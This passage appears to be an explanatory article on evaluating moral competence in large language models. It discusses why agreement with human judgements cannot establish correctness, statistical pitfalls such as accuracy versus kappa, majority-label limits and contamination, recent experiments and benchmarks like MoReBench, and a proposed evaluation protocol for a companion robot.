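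*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) similarly distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also warn that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so a good result with one prompt may not carry over to another.

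### Why agreement cannot establish correctness

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral judgement with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A proof can expose such a mistake in arithmetic, but moral questions have no such check.

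*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) concludes that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark is a dataset with a method of scoring, and scoring needs a ground truth. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims have one. Realists hold that "murder is wrong" states a fact, emotivists say it expresses an attitude, and error theorists say it is false because there are no moral facts. A researcher who marks moral answers right or wrong has therefore assumed that moral facts exist and that people can discover them.

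In the Moral Machine, an online game, people chose whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Comparing the car's software with the players' average choice would show how closely it follows their stated preferences, which are different from what the car ought to do. Philosophers also design such dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas may have no right answer against which to score the software.

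LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts exist, because no dataset can cover the endless rare situations in the real world. By that reasoning, a test of a diagnostic program would fail too, because no dataset covers every rare disease. Yet a test on common diseases is still useful evidence about the program. Their argument about ground truth is stronger, but it applies only to scores for how ethical a system is, not to scores for how well it predicts the judgements of a named group. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves want researchers to discuss values instead of ethics, so that researchers have to specify whose values they mean.

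People who doubt that moral facts exist still give reasons for their moral views, and some reasons are better than others. Counting votes does not show which side has better reasons. Snoswell and colleagues also note that the results of votes can contradict each other even if every voter is consistent. In this invented example, three judges agree that somebody deserves blame for missing a dinner if and only if they promised to come and could have come.

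| | Promised to come | Could have come | Deserves blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A system that matched the majority in every column would be 100% accurate and would break a rule that all three judges accept.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

Accuracy can mislead even as evidence that a classifier reproduces people's judgements. If people consider 80 of 100 test actions acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" is 80% accurate. Chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. Another program might correctly label 15 of the 20 unacceptable actions and mislabel 15 of the acceptable ones. It is also 80% accurate, but its kappa is 0.47, and it is more useful for detecting wrongdoing.

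Disagreement among people limits the possible score. If 60% of people accept an action, no single label can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. Over a whole test, the limit is the average consensus level. For a test with 50 unanimous actions, 30 with 80% consensus and 20 with 60%, it is

(50 × 100% + 30 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 100 = 86%

When 60% of people judge an action one way and 40% the other, two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, so it predicts other people's judgements better than a typical person does. Scoring "better than humans" on such a test means that the program predicts the popular answer, which takes no moral skill.

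Majority-vote labels still limit the accuracy a classifier can reach when the panels are small. If 60% of a population holds a view, the majority of a random panel of five will share it only 68% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the population's majority view would therefore get nearly a third of such labels wrong. With panels of 25, it would match the label about 85% of the time.

Lourie and colleagues estimated the limit for forum verdicts from the votes themselves. Their method uses how votes split across the whole dataset to estimate the likely true split for each item. In a simulation with only three annotators per item, its estimates were off by about 1% for accuracy and 3% for the F-score. Any team that keeps its individual votes could publish such a limit next to its results.

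Many teams drop disputed actions instead, which can raise measured accuracy without improving the program. A program that is right about 95% of 60 clear actions and 60% of 40 disputed ones is 81% accurate on all 100 actions, but 95% accurate without the disputed ones. The praise experiment and ETHICS both left out disputed cases. This is reasonable for a filter that only has to catch obvious wrongs, but for an adviser it removes the cases where people most want help, since most people already know, as Russo and colleagues remark, that they shouldn't steal sweets from a toddler.

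### Unanswered questions and familiar ones

A program can also score higher by leaving harder questions unanswered, as with the 94% for recognising praiseworthy actions. Whether skipping questions is an advantage depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose program A answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while program B answers all 100 and gets 80 right. B gives 35 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so A is better if a wrong answer does more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right answer does good. A fairer comparison would let B skip the 50 questions on which its confidence is lowest.

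LaCroix and Luccioni point out that the labels available to a classifier rarely include "I don't know", an answer people can always give. Snoswell and colleagues found that only three of 69 papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

It is safer to collect actions from one group of people and judgements from another. In the praise experiment, the judges wrote many of the actions themselves. Someone who labels an action they invented already knows the intended answer, so agreement will be higher than for an action they came across by chance.

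A language model may have already seen the test questions during training. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of the 69 papers used fixed test cases, which may end up in a later model's training data. If a model remembers the answers to 40% of a test and gets 70% of the unfamiliar questions right, it will score 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, and researchers can't tell from that score alone how much came from memory. Questions written after the model's training ended, like the forum posts that Russo and colleagues used, are safer, provided researchers keep them private and replace them regularly. A lower score on new questions than on old ones of similar difficulty suggests that the model had seen some of the old ones.

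The human answers can be contaminated as well. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online survey platforms may be compromised. In one study it cites, language models contributed to up to 45% of submissions. If 30% of the supposed judges paste in the tested model's own answer and the others agree with it 70% of the time, the measured agreement is 79%. The estimates vary too widely to show how common this is, but they are a good reason to question at least some judges in person.

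### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most moral test cases contain little except the facts that matter, so the author has already done part of the work of picking them out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested how much this helps language models in two experiments, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They used GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

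The first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published sources, including Moral Stories. The models and 22 people recruited online had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and identify what further information would help. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of these five tasks.

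For the second experiment, the researchers wrote scenarios based on unpublished stories, with the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant details. GPT-4o removed morally loaded language, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the final 12. Professional philosophers also answered this time, and 586 people compared the answers.

The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a coefficient β. The probability that raters prefer its answer to that of a non-expert is

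1 / (1 + e^−β)

For Claude in the second experiment, β was −0.35 for identifying relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The table shows these probabilities for the same task. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Answers from | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
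| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

On the published vignettes, no model was significantly worse than the non-experts on any task. On the new scenarios, three of the six models were worse at identifying relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but it is only partial, because the other three models identified features about as well as people did, and no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than people at noticing missing information.

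Several things besides the buried facts could have contributed. The second experiment had different human answers and mostly British raters, while most raters in the first lived in the US or Canada. In both experiments, the researchers selected the best human answer to each vignette, usually from four to six, but took each model's first answer, which favours people. Hundreds of raters judged only 12 answers from each system, so the results are much more precise about those answers than about the systems in general.

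The study was designed to go beyond popular verdicts, but it still decided which reasoning was best by a popular vote among raters who were not experts. Philosophers did no better than other people on any task. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help with everyday conflicts, or perhaps the raters could not recognise better analysis. The raters did not agree strongly. On average, about 73% of them preferred the more popular answer in a pair, but if eight raters chose at random, the more popular answer would still get about 64% of the votes.

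### Newer tests of moral competence

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues compared a model's answers with each other instead of using raters. They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers converted the lists to embeddings and measured their cosine similarity. Depending on the model, the similarity averaged 0.80 to 0.86 between the clean and altered versions of a case, and 0.57 to 0.69 between unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

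This result is more optimistic than the IASEAI experiments but does not contradict them. Like a low flip rate, stability does not prove good judgement, as Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives the same vague list for every case will look stable. Comparing against lists for unrelated cases also sets a low standard. If two runs on the same clean case had a similarity of 0.95, a score of 0.83 would be a substantial change.

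*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a benchmark for the reasoning behind a verdict. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing points that a good analysis should cover, and a language model checks which points an answer includes. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the scores underestimate the models. On 100 of the dilemmas, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 68%, but the rubrics it wrote when asked to covered 88% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics did not meet MoReBench's requirement to be general. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' scores on the same answers by an average of 18.4 points.

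Small models scored about as well as a large one on the rubric-writing test, which casts doubt on what it measures. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points and Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models know nearly as much about moral considerations as large ones, or a long list of general points will match most rubrics. Scoring each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for a different dilemma would help to separate these explanations. Using one language model to mark another also assumes that the marker already has the ability being tested.

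Other proposals test whether a model's moral judgements are consistent with one another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes checking such structural conditions before deciding which values a model should have. These tests don't require agreed answers, but a model that consistently ranked obedience above everything else could pass a transitivity test.

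Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Only ten of the papers they surveyed checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. Deciding where that range ends is also a moral judgement, but one that is easier to defend than a single right answer to every question.

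### A protocol

Suppose a company in Hokkaido wants a companion robot to comment on what older people tell it they have done. The sample sizes suggested below are large enough to avoid most of the problems described above.

1. Name the population before collecting any data, for example people over 65 living in Hokkaido in the year of the test. Recruit them through community centres and care homes as well as online, and interview some in person to check that the answers are their own.

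2. Collect 500 actions that people like the robot's users have described, all from after the training of every model in the test. Nobody who supplied an action should judge it. Keep the actions private and keep the disputed ones in. An accuracy of 80% on 500 actions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points on 50 actions.

3. Get at least 25 judgements of each action from people who have not seen anyone else's. Ask whether the action was acceptable and, separately, whether the person deserves credit or blame. Let judges say that they need to know more.

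4. Ask the system for its own verdict and for the share of the population that would give each answer. Publish the average difference between the predicted and actual shares, along with accuracy, kappa, coverage and the estimated human limit. Even a system that knew opinion was evenly divided would differ from a panel of 25 by about 8 points on average.

5. Write two new versions of 100 of the actions. One changes a detail that should not matter, and the other changes something that should, such as the person's reason or whether they had a choice. Decide which is which in advance, and show each version to different judges. If people respond to a detail that should not matter, such as somebody's accent, do not give the system credit for copying them.

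6. Run every version at least five times with the settings that users will have, and report the flip rate after an edit next to the rate for plain reruns.

7. Weight the errors by the harm they would do. Agree on the weights before seeing any results, and include people who would have to live with the mistakes.

The weights given to different errors can change which robot ranks higher. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for failing to praise a good action and 10 for praising a harmful one. A robot that misses 30 good actions and praises 2 harmful ones gets 50 penalty points. Another that misses 10 and praises 6 makes half as many errors but gets 70 points. Other people may reasonably choose different weights, so the company should publish the number of errors of each kind and let them calculate their own totals.
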